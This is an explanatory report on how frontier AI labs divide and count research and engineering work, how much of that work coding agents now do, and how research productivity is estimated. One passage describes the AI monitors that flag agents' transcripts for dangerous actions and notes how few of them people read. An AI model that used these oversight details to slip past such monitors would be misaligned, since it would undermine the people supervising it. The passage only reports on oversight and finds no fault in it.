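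He also described the two jobs as nearly merging. In his view, researchers in older organizations wrote prototypes and passed them to engineers to clean up, but with large models even the prototype needed serious engineering. He noted that the GPT-3 paper's first two authors were engineers. Some of Anthropic's purest engineers spent weeks studying learning curves and testing network designs, and one of its purest researchers spent a week rewriting the software that machines use to call one another.

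Brockman likewise wrote in his 2022 essay that the field needed more people with strong software skills, but he did not say that engineers were harder to find than scientists. He thought engineers with no machine learning background could contribute from their first day at OpenAI. Yet he had seen only about half of such engineers who entered the field succeed, mainly because many of their intuitions from other software no longer applied.

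Coding agents have since made the ability to write code less scarce. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase as of May. The company says that writing code and running experiments now take "almost nothing in human time", though they still require computing power. It thinks people still have an advantage, for now, in research taste, meaning skill at choosing which questions and experiments are worth the time and compute. Anthropic sells Claude as a coding agent, so it has a commercial reason to present the change as large.

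The change came faster than most of Owen's participants expected. All eight predicted that any automation over the following five years would concentrate on engineering, but only two thought agents would write and run experiments from a plain-language description within that time. Less than two years later, an Anthropic employee reported having written no code for about five months.

Automated coding does not necessarily return the advantage to scientists. Anthropic finds that Claude still has large gaps in judgment when choosing goals in both engineering and research. An engineer who can decide what a training system needs next may be as hard to replace as a scientist who can pick a promising hypothesis. Anthropic also argues that major new ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, engineering judgment remains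 valuable even when agents write the code, and scientists play a smaller role than Sutskever suggests.

Agents may also bring the two jobs closer together. A scientist who once needed an engineer to set up an experiment can increasingly do it with an agent, and an engineer can test an idea without waiting for a scientist. Another Anthropic employee recalled that colleagues used to ask one another for small favors, such as help getting a script to run, and now ask Claude instead. The employee regretted the change because each request had also been a chance for two people to work together.

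## Who should be counted as an AI researcher?

Many people at frontier labs do both research and engineering, so the number of AI researchers depends heavily on who is counting. Official research surveys, US job statistics, company accounts and the labs themselves all use different definitions. Under different definitions, the same lab can have a few hundred researchers or a few thousand, and estimates of how productive AI research is can vary just as much.

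### Four definitions

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, sets the rules for official research statistics. Its *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), still the current edition, defines researchers as "professionals engaged in the conception or creation of new knowledge". They can create it by developing software and techniques as well as theories. Technicians apply existing concepts and methods, normally under a researcher's supervision, and operate and maintain research equipment. Supporting staff serve a research project directly in some other way. This category includes an accountant who works for one research team, but not one in a central office that handles many teams' budgets.

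The manual sorts people by what they do. Job title, degree and seniority may be useful clues, but none of them is enough. It can count a technician with only a secondary education as a researcher, or someone on a researcher's contract as a technician. Managers who plan the scientific and technical side of the work also count as researchers.

Statisticians measure these groups both by headcount and in full-time equivalents, which are the hours people spend on research and development divided by normal working hours. Ten people who each spend half their time on R&D count as ten heads and five full-time equivalents. Both totals should normally exclude anyone who spends less than a tenth of the year, about 20 working days, on R&D.

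The rules are hard to apply to an AI lab. The manual lists carrying out experiments, tests and analyses as a typical task for technicians, and describes a researcher's tasks in nearly the same words. It also lists developing software as a task for researchers and preparing computer programs as one for technicians. A research engineer who codes and runs a training experiment could match either description. Supervision might distinguish the two roles in a chemistry laboratory, but it helps less when engineers choose many of their own experiments, as Ziegler did at OpenAI.

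Some of a lab's work isn't research and development (R&D). The OECD counts a software project as R&D only if it depends on a scientific or technological advance and aims to resolve an uncertainty systematically. Creating a more efficient algorithm with new techniques qualifies, but routine maintenance and adding features to an existing program don't. Routine debugging counts only before experimental development ends, so looking for the cause of a failure in an experimental training run would probably qualify, while fixing the finished chatbot usually would not.

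In US job statistics, each worker has only one occupation code. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Classification principles*, the code depends on the work a person performs. If a job fits two occupations, it goes to the one that requires more skill. If there is no measurable difference in skill, it goes to the one the worker spends more time on.

Most technical staff at a lab could be classified under one of two occupation codes. One is *Computer and Information Research Scientists*, which O\*NET OnLine, the Labor Department's database of occupations, defines as people who research fundamental computer science "as theorists, designers, or inventors". Research scientist is one of its sample titles, and most jobs in this group require graduate school.

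The alternative code, software developer, usually requires a bachelor's degree. O\*NET OnLine lists infrastructure engineer as one of the job titles for software developers, and its description of their work begins with the word "research". Because the research code requires more preparation, the skill rule would probably assign it to a job that combines both kinds of work, even if research took up only a small part of the week.

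In 2024 the United States had 40,300 computer and information research scientists and 1,693,800 software developers, or 42 developers for every scientist. Reclassifying 1% of the developers as research scientists would increase the number of scientists by 42%. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) considers the research scientist category the closest match for a researcher at a frontier lab, but finds its list of tasks far too vague to describe the job. One task, for example, is to analyze problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software. US agencies are revising the whole occupational classification system for 2028.

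Company accounts are broader, because their research and development category usually includes product engineers. They may also miss outside researchers. The OECD's scheme records employees' pay under labor costs but outside researchers' fees under other current costs, so an estimate of research staff based on payroll will leave those researchers out. Industry codes don't help either, because they classify companies and give no information about their staff. Anthropic's share filing, for example, lists its industry as 7372, the US code for packaged software.

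The labs' own definitions can be broad in a different way. *Research acceleration*, OpenAI's September 2026 report on how its staff use coding agents, counts every member of the research organization as a "researcher", including some who build infrastructure, manage projects or otherwise support the work.

OpenAI's definition affects how to read its averages. The company reports agent use per researcher but experiments per "active experimenter", presumably a smaller group. Suppose an organization of 1,000 people ran 2,000 experiments in a month, but only 400 of them ran any. That would be two experiments per researcher or five per experimenter. Both averages would be correct, but comparing either with another lab's would require knowing whom each lab counted.

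### The same people under each definition

All of the definitions count a scientist who spends all week devising training methods as an AI researcher, but they differ on many of that scientist's colleagues. In the table below, the lab's usage follows OpenAI's, and everyone except the product engineer belongs to the research organization.

| Person | Research survey | US occupation code | Company accounts | Lab's usage |
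|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist who devises training methods | Researcher | Research scientist | R&D | Researcher |
| Scientist who mostly repairs crashing runs | Researcher or technician | Research scientist | R&D | Researcher |
| Engineer who develops a new number format for training | Researcher | Either code | R&D | Researcher |
| Engineer who maintains the research cluster | Technician | Software developer | R&D | Researcher |
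| Budget manager for one research team | Supporting staff | Manager | R&D | Researcher |
| Engineer who adds features to the chatbot | Usually none | Software developer | R&D | Not a researcher |

A statistician could dispute several of these entries. Developing a number format can be research, as DeepSeek's 8-bit training was, so the research survey should count an engineer who does this work as a researcher, whatever their job title. Someone assigning US occupation codes who saw only the title "software engineer" might well classify the same person differently.

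Cluster engineers are common and hard to classify. The research survey counts them as technicians because a training cluster is research equipment. If the same machines also serve customers, the time engineers spend supporting that use is not research and development. A survey would have to split their hours, but they may not know how much of the cluster's load comes from scientists and how much from customers.

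### Counting an invented lab

Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees. An analyst could count only people with the title "research scientist", everyone who spends much of the year creating or testing new ideas, or everyone in the research department. The numbers below are invented.

| Group | Employees | By title | By task | By department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research scientists | 300 | 300 | 270 | 300 |
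| Research engineers | 500 | 0 | 350 | 500 |
| Infrastructure engineers for research | 300 | 0 | 50 | 300 |
| Research managers and support | 100 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Product and serving engineers | 1,300 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Sales, administration and others | 2,500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **5,000** | **300** | **800** | **1,200** |

The lab has 300, 800 or 1,200 researchers (6%, 16% or 24% of its staff), depending on how they are counted. Counting by task removes 30 research scientists who only write internal tools with known methods, like the newly hired scientist at Meta whom Piskala describes, and adds 100 people outside the research department, such as engineers who invent a faster way to serve models.

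A fourth count would use the research and development category in company accounts. If that category includes the 1,300 product and serving engineers, it covers 2,500 people, more than eight times the number of research scientists. A fifth count would use hours spent on research. If the 800 people in the task count spend half their time on research on average, they amount to 400 full-time equivalents.

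Counting by task comes closest to the OECD's definition but is the hardest method to carry out. A personnel database lists titles and departments, but somebody has to find out what each of the 500 research engineers does. Two careful analysts could easily disagree about whether 250 or 450 of them create new knowledge.

### Data workers and contractors

None of these totals includes the outside workers who write, label and rate training data. These workers may be a lab's largest group, and whether they are counted can depend on their contracts.

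Under the OECD's rules, outsiders count as research personnel if they are fully integrated into the lab's own projects and the lab manages their work. They don't count if the lab buys a service without agreeing on which individuals will provide it. A contract physicist who writes difficult problems, then works with the lab's team to find out which ones improve the model, would be an external researcher. Someone who picks the better of two answers for a labeling company would normally be part of a purchased service. If a staffing agency placed that person on the lab's team, they might count as a technician or supporting staff in a survey.

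Data collection counts as research and development only when it is an integral part of a research project. Ratings that a team gathers to test a new training method would meet this condition, but a standing order for 100,000 more routine ratings might not.

There is a reasonable argument for leaving raters out altogether. The manual excludes volunteer subjects in clinical trials, although the research could not happen without them, and raters are similar in that they supply judgments for other people to study. But raters are paid, follow written instructions and often need training, and in those respects they are more like technicians who record measurements.

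The choice can matter more than everything else in the count. Suppose the invented lab also uses 10,000 data workers, each for five hours of a 40-hour week. Together they would provide 1,250 full-time equivalents, more than the whole research department. If each worked only three hours, they would still provide 750, but a survey that strictly applied the OECD's threshold of a tenth of full time (four hours) would record none of them.

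Moving data work from suppliers to direct employees would also raise a lab's headcount without changing how much human labor goes into the model.

### Measuring the return to research

These choices matter most when someone tries to work out how much progress a given amount of research labor produces. Let A be efficiency, meaning how much capability a lab gets from a given amount of training computation, and let L be research labor. A common economic model is

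g_A = θ × L^λ / A^β

Here g_A is the growth rate of efficiency, and θ (theta) is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much additional researchers help, given that some will duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder further improvements are to find as efficiency rises.

When growth is steady, g_A stays the same from year to year, so L^λ and A^β must grow at the same rate. The first grows λ times as fast as L, and the second β times as fast as A. If g_L is the growth rate of research labor, then

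λ × g_L = β × g_A

and therefore

r = λ / β = g_A / g_L

The ratio r, the return to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles each time research labor doubles. If r is 2, twice the labor goes with four times the efficiency.

For g_A, an analyst could use Epoch AI's estimate of about sixfold growth a year, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*. The formula uses continuous growth rates, the natural logarithms of yearly growth factors, so g_A is ln 6, or about 1.79. The growth of research labor is much less certain, and the two rates in this table are only illustrations. The calculation also leaves out computing power.

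| Growth of counted labor | g_L | r |
|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | 0.18 | 9.8 |
| Doubling every year | 0.69 | 2.6 |

If counted labor grows by 20% a year, each doubling of labor appears to make models about 900 times as efficient, compared with six times if counted labor doubles every year. Both cases describe the same progress and differ only in how many people are counted.

Both values of r are probably too high as measures of what people alone contribute, because labs have also had far more computing power for experiments. The formula also assumes that labor and efficiency have been growing steadily for some time. After a burst of hiring, g_L rises at once, but the new hires' ideas may take a year or more to improve a model, so r will look too low for a while.

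### Why a changing staff mix distorts the result

An undercount does not change r as long as the analyst misses the same fraction of research staff every year. If the true numbers are 200, 400 and 800 in successive years, an analyst who always misses half counts 100, 200 and 400. Both series double every year, so both give the same r.

The trouble starts when the missing share changes. Let s be the share of research labor that a count includes. The counted labor is s × L, and its growth rate is

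g_counted = g_L + g_s

where g_s is the growth rate of the share. If the share is constant, g_s is zero and the error disappears. If the share is falling, counted labor grows too slowly and r comes out too high.

A shift toward engineers could have this effect. In the invented example below, a lab's research staff doubles every year while the number of staff with the title "scientist" grows by 20%.

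| Year | Scientists | All research staff | Scientists' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 1 | 120 | 400 | 30% |
| 2 | 144 | 800 | 18% |
| 3 | 173 | 1,600 | 11% |

Counting only scientists gives an r of 9.8, compared with 2.6 for the whole research staff. If the additional engineers helped produce the efficiency gains, an analyst who counts only scientists credits them with the engineers' work.

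Changing the definition partway through can distort the estimate of r even more. If the hypothetical lab of 5,000 people switched from counting titles to counting its research department, its researcher count would rise from 300 to 1,200 in a year without any new hires. The growth rate of counted labor would be ln 4, or 1.39, and r for that year would fall to 1.3.

Even a consistently defined headcount can be misleading if people start to spend their time differently. Suppose coding agents take over so much implementation that, over two years, a fixed staff of 1,000 goes from spending 30% of its hours choosing and interpreting experiments to spending 60%. Labor measured by headcount would not have grown, and r would be infinite, but labor measured by hours spent choosing and interpreting experiments would have doubled, and r would be 5.2. Neither measure includes the agents' own work.

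Different measures of AI labor can grow at very different rates. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* found that, from 2015 to 2022, US job postings for AI software positions grew by 31.7% a year, while bachelor's degrees in relevant fields grew by 8.2% and doctorates by 2.9%. For any given growth in efficiency, using doctorates for L would give an r nearly ten times as high as using postings. Postings measure demand and degrees measure new graduates, so neither is a good measure of the people at work, but analysts who lack better data may have to rely on something similar.

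### Narrow and broad counts

A narrow count is best for questions about who originates ideas. It could help estimate how many people could lead the research at a new lab, or how much a lab would lose if a few of them left. Including every cluster engineer would obscure these estimates, because most of them could not lead research. The count still has to be based on people's work rather than their titles, since some engineers produce new methods and some people with the title of scientist do not.

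A broad count suits questions about how much labor it takes to build a model, what that labor costs and how many jobs coding agents might change. The Council of Economic Advisers groups machine learning engineers, software engineers and research scientists with people who create and curate data. It wanted to know whether the country had enough people with the right skills, including those working in other fields. US universities awarded 205 doctorates in artificial intelligence in 2022, compared with 1,484 in computer science, and many of the computer science graduates could also work on AI.

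A broad count has no obvious place to stop, because training depends on the people who design chips, build data centers and generate electricity. The Council acknowledges this but leaves general construction and the power industry out of its classification. The US power industry alone had 412,000 workers in 2024, enough to far outnumber the AI researchers in any count.

To measure research productivity, the best rule is to count the labor that produces whatever A measures. L should therefore include data engineers whose work raises efficiency and, in principle, contractors. It should exclude salespeople and, if A measures capability per operation, engineers who only keep chips busier. This count is broader than research scientists alone, narrower than research and development in company accounts, and doesn't match any one department.

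Labs could produce such a count. Epoch AI's list divides AI research and development into more than sixty tasks in six groups, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. One group includes keeping models available to customers, and an analyst would have to exclude that work. OpenAI has used the six groups to sort the output of its coding agents, but its September report doesn't break down people's hours this way. Two breakdowns of hours, made a year apart by the same rules, would be enough for a first estimate of g_L. The estimate would still work if the breakdowns left out many people, as long as they left out the same share each time.

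## Which parts of the work can AI already do?

AI agents now write most of the code at the leading labs, monitor training runs and help people fix broken tools. They seldom decide what a lab should work on. The evidence only partly supports the idea that AI is taking over engineers' work before scientists' work, because agents still fail at some of the hardest engineering, and in a controlled test one model designed experiments more efficiently than human experts.

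### Sixty tasks in six groups

The list of tasks that Epoch AI published in June 2026 came from a review of earlier studies and from brainstorming. The list doesn't assign its six groups of tasks to jobs, but the traditional division between scientists and engineers suggests who would have done most of each:

| Group | What it covers | Who traditionally did it |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to spend resources | Senior scientists and managers |
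| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Scientists for the ideas, engineers for the specifications |
| Build | Code and datasets | Research engineers and data engineers |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving | Infrastructure engineers |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, other people's work | Mainly scientists |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Both |

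These groups match the split between science and engineering only loosely. "Run" is almost all engineering, since it covers monitoring runs, keeping clusters healthy and keeping models available to customers. "Design" contains both kinds of work, so we can't tell from a figure for the whole group whether AI is taking over science or engineering. Debugging a strange result, which Owen's participants described as part of research, could come under "build", "run" or "analyze".

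Epoch AI rated each task by how much current AI automates it:

| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Occasional help, such as looking something up, without changing how people work |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task while a person does most of it and checks everything |
| 3 | Does large parts under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together |
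| 4 | Completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

The ratings are the staff's own judgments, and Epoch AI calls them quite subjective. Counting highly rated tasks would also be a poor way to measure how much of the labor AI can do, because tasks differ so much in size. If AI led half of the sixty tasks, those thirty might once have taken 10% of a lab's hours or 90%. The list also describes how people work today, and agents may not need some of those tasks, such as writing memos that summarize results for colleagues.

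### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

In September 2026, OpenAI published a breakdown of its coding agents' output into these groups. Most of the text from January was code for research and infrastructure. By August every kind of use had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning still made up a minimal share.

Measured by volume, most of what the agents did was engineers' work. But volume understates the importance of planning, which takes few words. If an agent writes 50,000 tokens of code for a project and then a 500-token recommendation to abandon it, planning makes up only about 1% of its output, even though the recommendation determines whether anyone uses the code.

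OpenAI's internal support offers better evidence that agents have replaced some human work. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments would not run. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them to spend the time improving its systems. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main channels for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other channel staffed by people where those questions went instead. Better tools might explain part of the decline, but OpenAI's staff say the agents are very good at this kind of troubleshooting. The engineers spent less of their time answering colleagues but still had plenty of other work.

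OpenAI also measures how long its agents run, in agent-workdays of eight hours. Until June 2026, the research organization's agents ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. In October the figure was 5.7, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which covers *The jagged frontier*, OpenAI's November 18 update.

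These figures are less dramatic than they sound because agents can run around the clock. One that does so counts as three agent-workdays a day, so 3.1 is roughly one such agent for every person at work, and 5.7 is nearly two. An agent may also spend much of its running time waiting. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, cites two figures from Anthropic: about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time in August, and its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. If that percentage applied to all 30,000, about 6,000 would have been working at any moment, or roughly one per employee.

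Use is also uneven. In mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organization used a little over $600 of agent computing a day at customer prices, while those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. By October, the median had reached $2,400. An average of 5.7 agent-workdays per person could therefore reflect moderate use by many people and much heavier use by a few who run large teams of agents.

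Among OpenAI's departments, agent use grew fastest in research. OpenAI reports that the median active user there produced 56 times as much text with its agents and chatbots in June 2026 as in November 2025, compared with 27 times in engineering. AI could still be taking on engineering work first, because engineers may have started from a higher level. For example, if the median engineer produced 10 units of text in November and the median researcher 4, the engineer would still have been ahead in June, with 270 units to the researcher's 224. Much of what the researchers delegated was also code.

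### Easy and hard engineering

Success rates are more informative than hours of running time, because an agent can run for a long time without producing anything useful. OpenAI sorted tasks by how long they would take a person and used an AI classifier to judge whether agents completed what researchers asked for. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to intervene at least once.

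The November update measures the share of tasks that agents finished without human intervention. According to The Rundown AI, that share rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. That still leaves nearly two thirds of the longer tasks for people to fix or do themselves.

Some of the improvement may have come from researchers, who changed what they delegated and may have learned which requests tend to work. Suppose agents always succeed at 60% of monitoring tasks and 20% of difficult coding tasks. If monitoring goes from 10% of requests to 65%, overall success rises from 24% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. The real agents surely improved too, since OpenAI released stronger models during the year, but the published rates don't separate the two effects.

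Success also depends heavily on the type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). Engineers traditionally do both kinds of work. The gap might partly reflect task length, since rewriting inference software can take much longer than checking a run. Even so, a lab that has automated its monitoring may still need its best systems programmers.

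Tests outside the labs point to a similar difficulty with low-level programming. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOLAB*, gave 17 models 36 tasks in which an agent starts with a working but poor solution and has two to twelve hours to improve it. Experts had drawn the tasks from problems they had met in their own work. On tasks that reward speed, the score is

s = ½ × log(old time / new time) / log(old time / reference time)

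where the reference is a solution written by a person. A score of 0.5 matches the reference, and the scale stops at 0 and 1. If the reference makes a program 10 times as fast, an agent that makes it 10 times as fast scores 0.5, and one that makes it 100 times as fast scores 1.

Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the models, averaged 0.67 on ordinary systems programming, better than the human reference, and 0.38 on kernels for graphics chips, worse than the reference. On a task where the reference ran 10 times as fast as the starting program, those scores would correspond to speedups of about 22 times and 6 times. There were only four kernel tasks, and Opus 4.6 is now several versions old, so the difference between the two kinds of engineering matters more than the exact scores. Xu and colleagues also found that success depended less on a model's first attempt than on whether it kept measuring and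 revising. Some models stopped early, and others used up their time without producing a valid solution.

### How Anthropic measured Claude's share

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, uses Epoch AI's scale for a broader measure of how much of the company's research and development AI performs. Anthropic found that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" corresponds to a rating of 4, so a person still supervised and approved the result.

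IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic arrived at the 26% figure. The company took about 15,000 model development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents for July. It arranged them in a tree of 542 entries, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the rating. The index gives more weight to tasks that take up more human working time.

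In August, Claude was at least a collaborator (a rating of 3 or higher) in more than 90% of the work at Anthropic, but it was not fully autonomous in any of it. Claude was at level 4 in 26% of the work. In more than 64%, it was at level 3, where it does large parts of the work but a person still makes the decisions and puts the parts together.

The rise from under 1% to 26% also looks steeper than a gradual change in ability would suggest, because the index counts only work above a cutoff. If a quarter of tasks moved from just below level 4 in February to just above it in August, the share that Claude leads would jump even though the work had changed only a little.

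Weighting tasks by human time also means that successful automation can reduce its own measured share if Anthropic updates the weights as people's work changes. For example, if two tasks take ten hours each and Claude leads one of them, it leads 50% of the work. If Claude's help then cuts the human time on that task to two hours while the other still takes ten, its share falls to 17%. Fixed weights would avoid this but would gradually stop reflecting how people spend their time.

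A more obvious weakness is that one Claude model rates the work of others. It might share their blind spots or take a confident record of a task at face value. Having people rate a sample of tasks they had done would help show how large the error is.

### Checking and deciding

Pistillo and colleagues divide the transfer of work to AI into execution, review and decision-making. They consider the transfer of execution nearly complete. Claude now writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase, up from more than 80% in May.

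Review is also shifting to AI, at least for catching dangerous behavior. AI monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them after further automatic filtering. OpenAI's figures imply that it escalates no more than one in 10,000 of its coding agents' records for review. These figures cover checks for harmful actions, so they don't show how often researchers read an agent's code or question its conclusions.

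Decision-making has shifted to AI the least. People at the labs still set the direction of research and authorize steps that are costly or hard to reverse, such as a large training run or the release of a model. Pistillo and colleagues also take the 26% figure to mean that companies are increasingly handing over important decisions, such as safety assessments, but the figure doesn't show this. An agent can complete most of a task from a general request without having any say in whether the task was worth doing, and at level 4 a person still approves the result.

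There are some early signs that AI can help design experiments and develop research ideas. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and people's only meaningful role was setting the direction. OpenAI researchers interviewed for the November update complained about the agents' judgment and "AI slop". They said the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed came from people, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

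A lab may leave a decision to people because AI agents make it badly, because the consequences are serious, or because senior people want to make it. Low use of AI for decisions therefore doesn't prove that AI is bad at them. Finding out whether judgment is the last skill AI will learn requires testing that judgment directly, rather than inferring it from what people choose to delegate.

### A test of experimental judgment

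*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) sets the research problem in advance and measures two parts of research taste: designing experiments and interpreting their results.

Each attempt involves two agents. The "Researcher", which is the model under test, describes an experiment in words and never writes the code for it. The "Coder" implements the experiment, runs it and reports the results, and the Researcher then decides what to try next. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so a model can't win by being a better programmer.

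The eight tasks cover work such as selecting pretraining data, training small language models and making models resist hostile prompts. An attempt may use 40 hours of computing on a single Nvidia H100 AI chip and last up to 120 hours in all. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that solutions don't end up in a model's training data.

Twenty-four people with research experience related to the tasks provided the human comparison. Some had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field before starting. They worked with the same Coder and the same limits as the models, but could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two people attempted each task, and the models were measured against the best attempt.

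The main result compares the computing needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = (expert's chip-hours) / (model's chip-hours)

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, which corresponds to reaching the expert's 40-hour score in about 17 hours. Each of the model's attempts cost about one thirtieth as much as a person's.

In this test, the model did the scientist's traditional part of the work better than the best expert, which is strong evidence against the view that AI takes over engineering first and judgment last. In the same year, OpenAI's agents failed at most of their complex inference coding. Some scientific judgment may therefore be easier to automate than some engineering.

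The size of the advantage is uncertain, partly because there are only eight tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so its true advantage on such tasks could be slight or more than fourfold. Another Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, had a multiplier of 1.68, but its interval included 1, the level of the experts. Both models refused one task, but removing it from all scores hardly changed their results.

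A model can also reach good results sooner without finding better ones, and the recent models have mainly improved in this way. The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But their final scores relative to the experts have improved steadily since 2023, doubling about every 14.6 months.

The tasks are also easier to judge than much real research. Each has a numerical score, quick feedback and a problem that somebody has already chosen. A scientist at a frontier lab may have to decide whether a result from a small model will hold in a run on thousands of chips, or whether a line of work that has failed for a year should continue for another, and can't test such decisions several times in a week. The human standard is also limited because it is the best result from only a few people per task, who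 worked without the AI help that most researchers now use. On the other hand, spending as much on the model as on the experts might have widened its lead.

Models have done less well on other tests that come closer to choosing a research direction. Anthropic compared the next steps people chose in research sessions with those its best model would have chosen. According to gentic.news, the model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. Choosing the next step in a session is still a much smaller decision than choosing the project.

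Anthropic has also tested how well models judge whole proposals, using a benchmark called TASTE. It contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the model has to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that another human researcher would agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. Fable 5, the best model in the test, agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, chance could account for much of the difference between Fable 5's score and guessing. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that disagreed with the researchers might sometimes have been right.

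Judgment is too broad a category to treat as the last thing AI will automate. Models already do well at choosing experiments when the question is fixed and results come back quickly. There is much less evidence that they can choose the question, especially when the answer may take months. Engineering divides similarly, between routine monitoring and systems work that is hard to get right. How quickly an agent can find out whether it has succeeded may predict automation better than the job title of whoever used to do the work.

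### Engineer and scientist in safety policies

The difference between the two jobs also appears in the labs' safety policies, which set levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had two thresholds for AI that improves AI. A model reached the lower one, "High", if it helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The upper one, "Critical", was fully automated AI research and development. The sign of it would be either an agent that surpassed human research scientists or, for several months, progress equal to a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

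In that policy, the engineer assists people and the scientist can work without them. The distinction made sense if AI would learn to implement other people's ideas long before it had good ideas of its own. TasteVal makes this order less certain. A model could choose experiments better than most scientists but still be unreliable at the engineering needed to run them at scale. Such a model would not fit neatly under either description.

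Anthropic's 2025 policy set its lower threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and its upper one at a dramatic acceleration in the rate of progress. Junior researchers at Anthropic do a good deal of engineering, so the lower threshold covered parts of both research and engineering jobs. It was also demanding in a different way from OpenAI's, because a model can be an excellent assistant long before it can fully replace even a junior employee.

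In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The intern is closer to the traditional research engineer, since people define its tasks. It is also less dependable than people might expect from its name, given that agents finished only 35% of tasks of four to eight hours without help in October.

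Anthropic's current policy has a threshold that doesn't refer to scientists or engineers. Pistillo and colleagues quote it as "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", and report that the company expects it may soon meet this definition. Anthropic can apply such a threshold without deciding where engineering ends and science begins, but it has to measure how much AI speeds up progress, which is harder than establishing whether an agent can do a given task.

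This difficulty has already led to disagreement between Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic's August 2026 assessment that the models the company had on July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative from the accompanying study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that the evidence could help competitors.

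## How much would automating the engineering speed up AI research?

If AI did all of a lab's engineering instantly, research would still take as long as the rest of the work. Amdahl's law expresses this as a formula. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the argument in the 1960s to show how little some programs gain from extra processors.

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of working time that AI automates, and s is how many times faster that part becomes.

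| Share of time automated (p) | Speed of that part (s) | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Unlimited | 2 times |
| 80% | Unlimited | 5 times |
| 95% | Unlimited | 20 times |
| 80% | 10 times | 3.6 times |

Suppose a project takes 80 hours of engineering and 20 hours of other work. If agents do the engineering ten times as fast, it takes 8 hours, and the project takes 28 hours instead of 100. Infinitely fast agents would save only another 8 hours. After that, the only way to go faster is to automate some of the other 20 hours of work.

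The limit rises more steeply as p approaches 100%. Increasing p from 50% to 60% raises the limit from 2 to 2.5, while increasing it from 90% to 95% raises the limit from 10 to 20. Pistillo and colleagues use the law to argue that labs have a growing incentive to automate whatever work people still do.

### Why p must come from hours

Suppose a lab has 40 scientists and 60 engineers. Going by job titles, p is 60% and the limit is 2.5. But if the scientists spend 70% of their hours on engineering and the engineers 90%, engineering takes up 82% of all hours and the limit is 5.6. If the lab renamed everyone an engineer, as xAI did, p calculated from job titles would be 100% and the speed-up would have no limit.

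Even the share of hours spent on engineering would overstate p, because agents can't do all of that work. If they could do three quarters of it, p would be about 62% and the limit 2.6. Without published hours, Kwa (2026), a note by a METR researcher, assumes that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, roughly the median of what people Kwa asked found reasonable. That gives a limit of 2, while a share of 75% would give 4.

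### What the law leaves out

Researchers spend part of a project waiting for experiments to run. A project might take four weeks of coding, one week of thinking and five weeks of waiting. Instant coding would shorten it from ten weeks to six, a speed-up of 1.7. Amdahl's law gives a limit of 5 if the waiting is left out, because coding is 80% of the working time.

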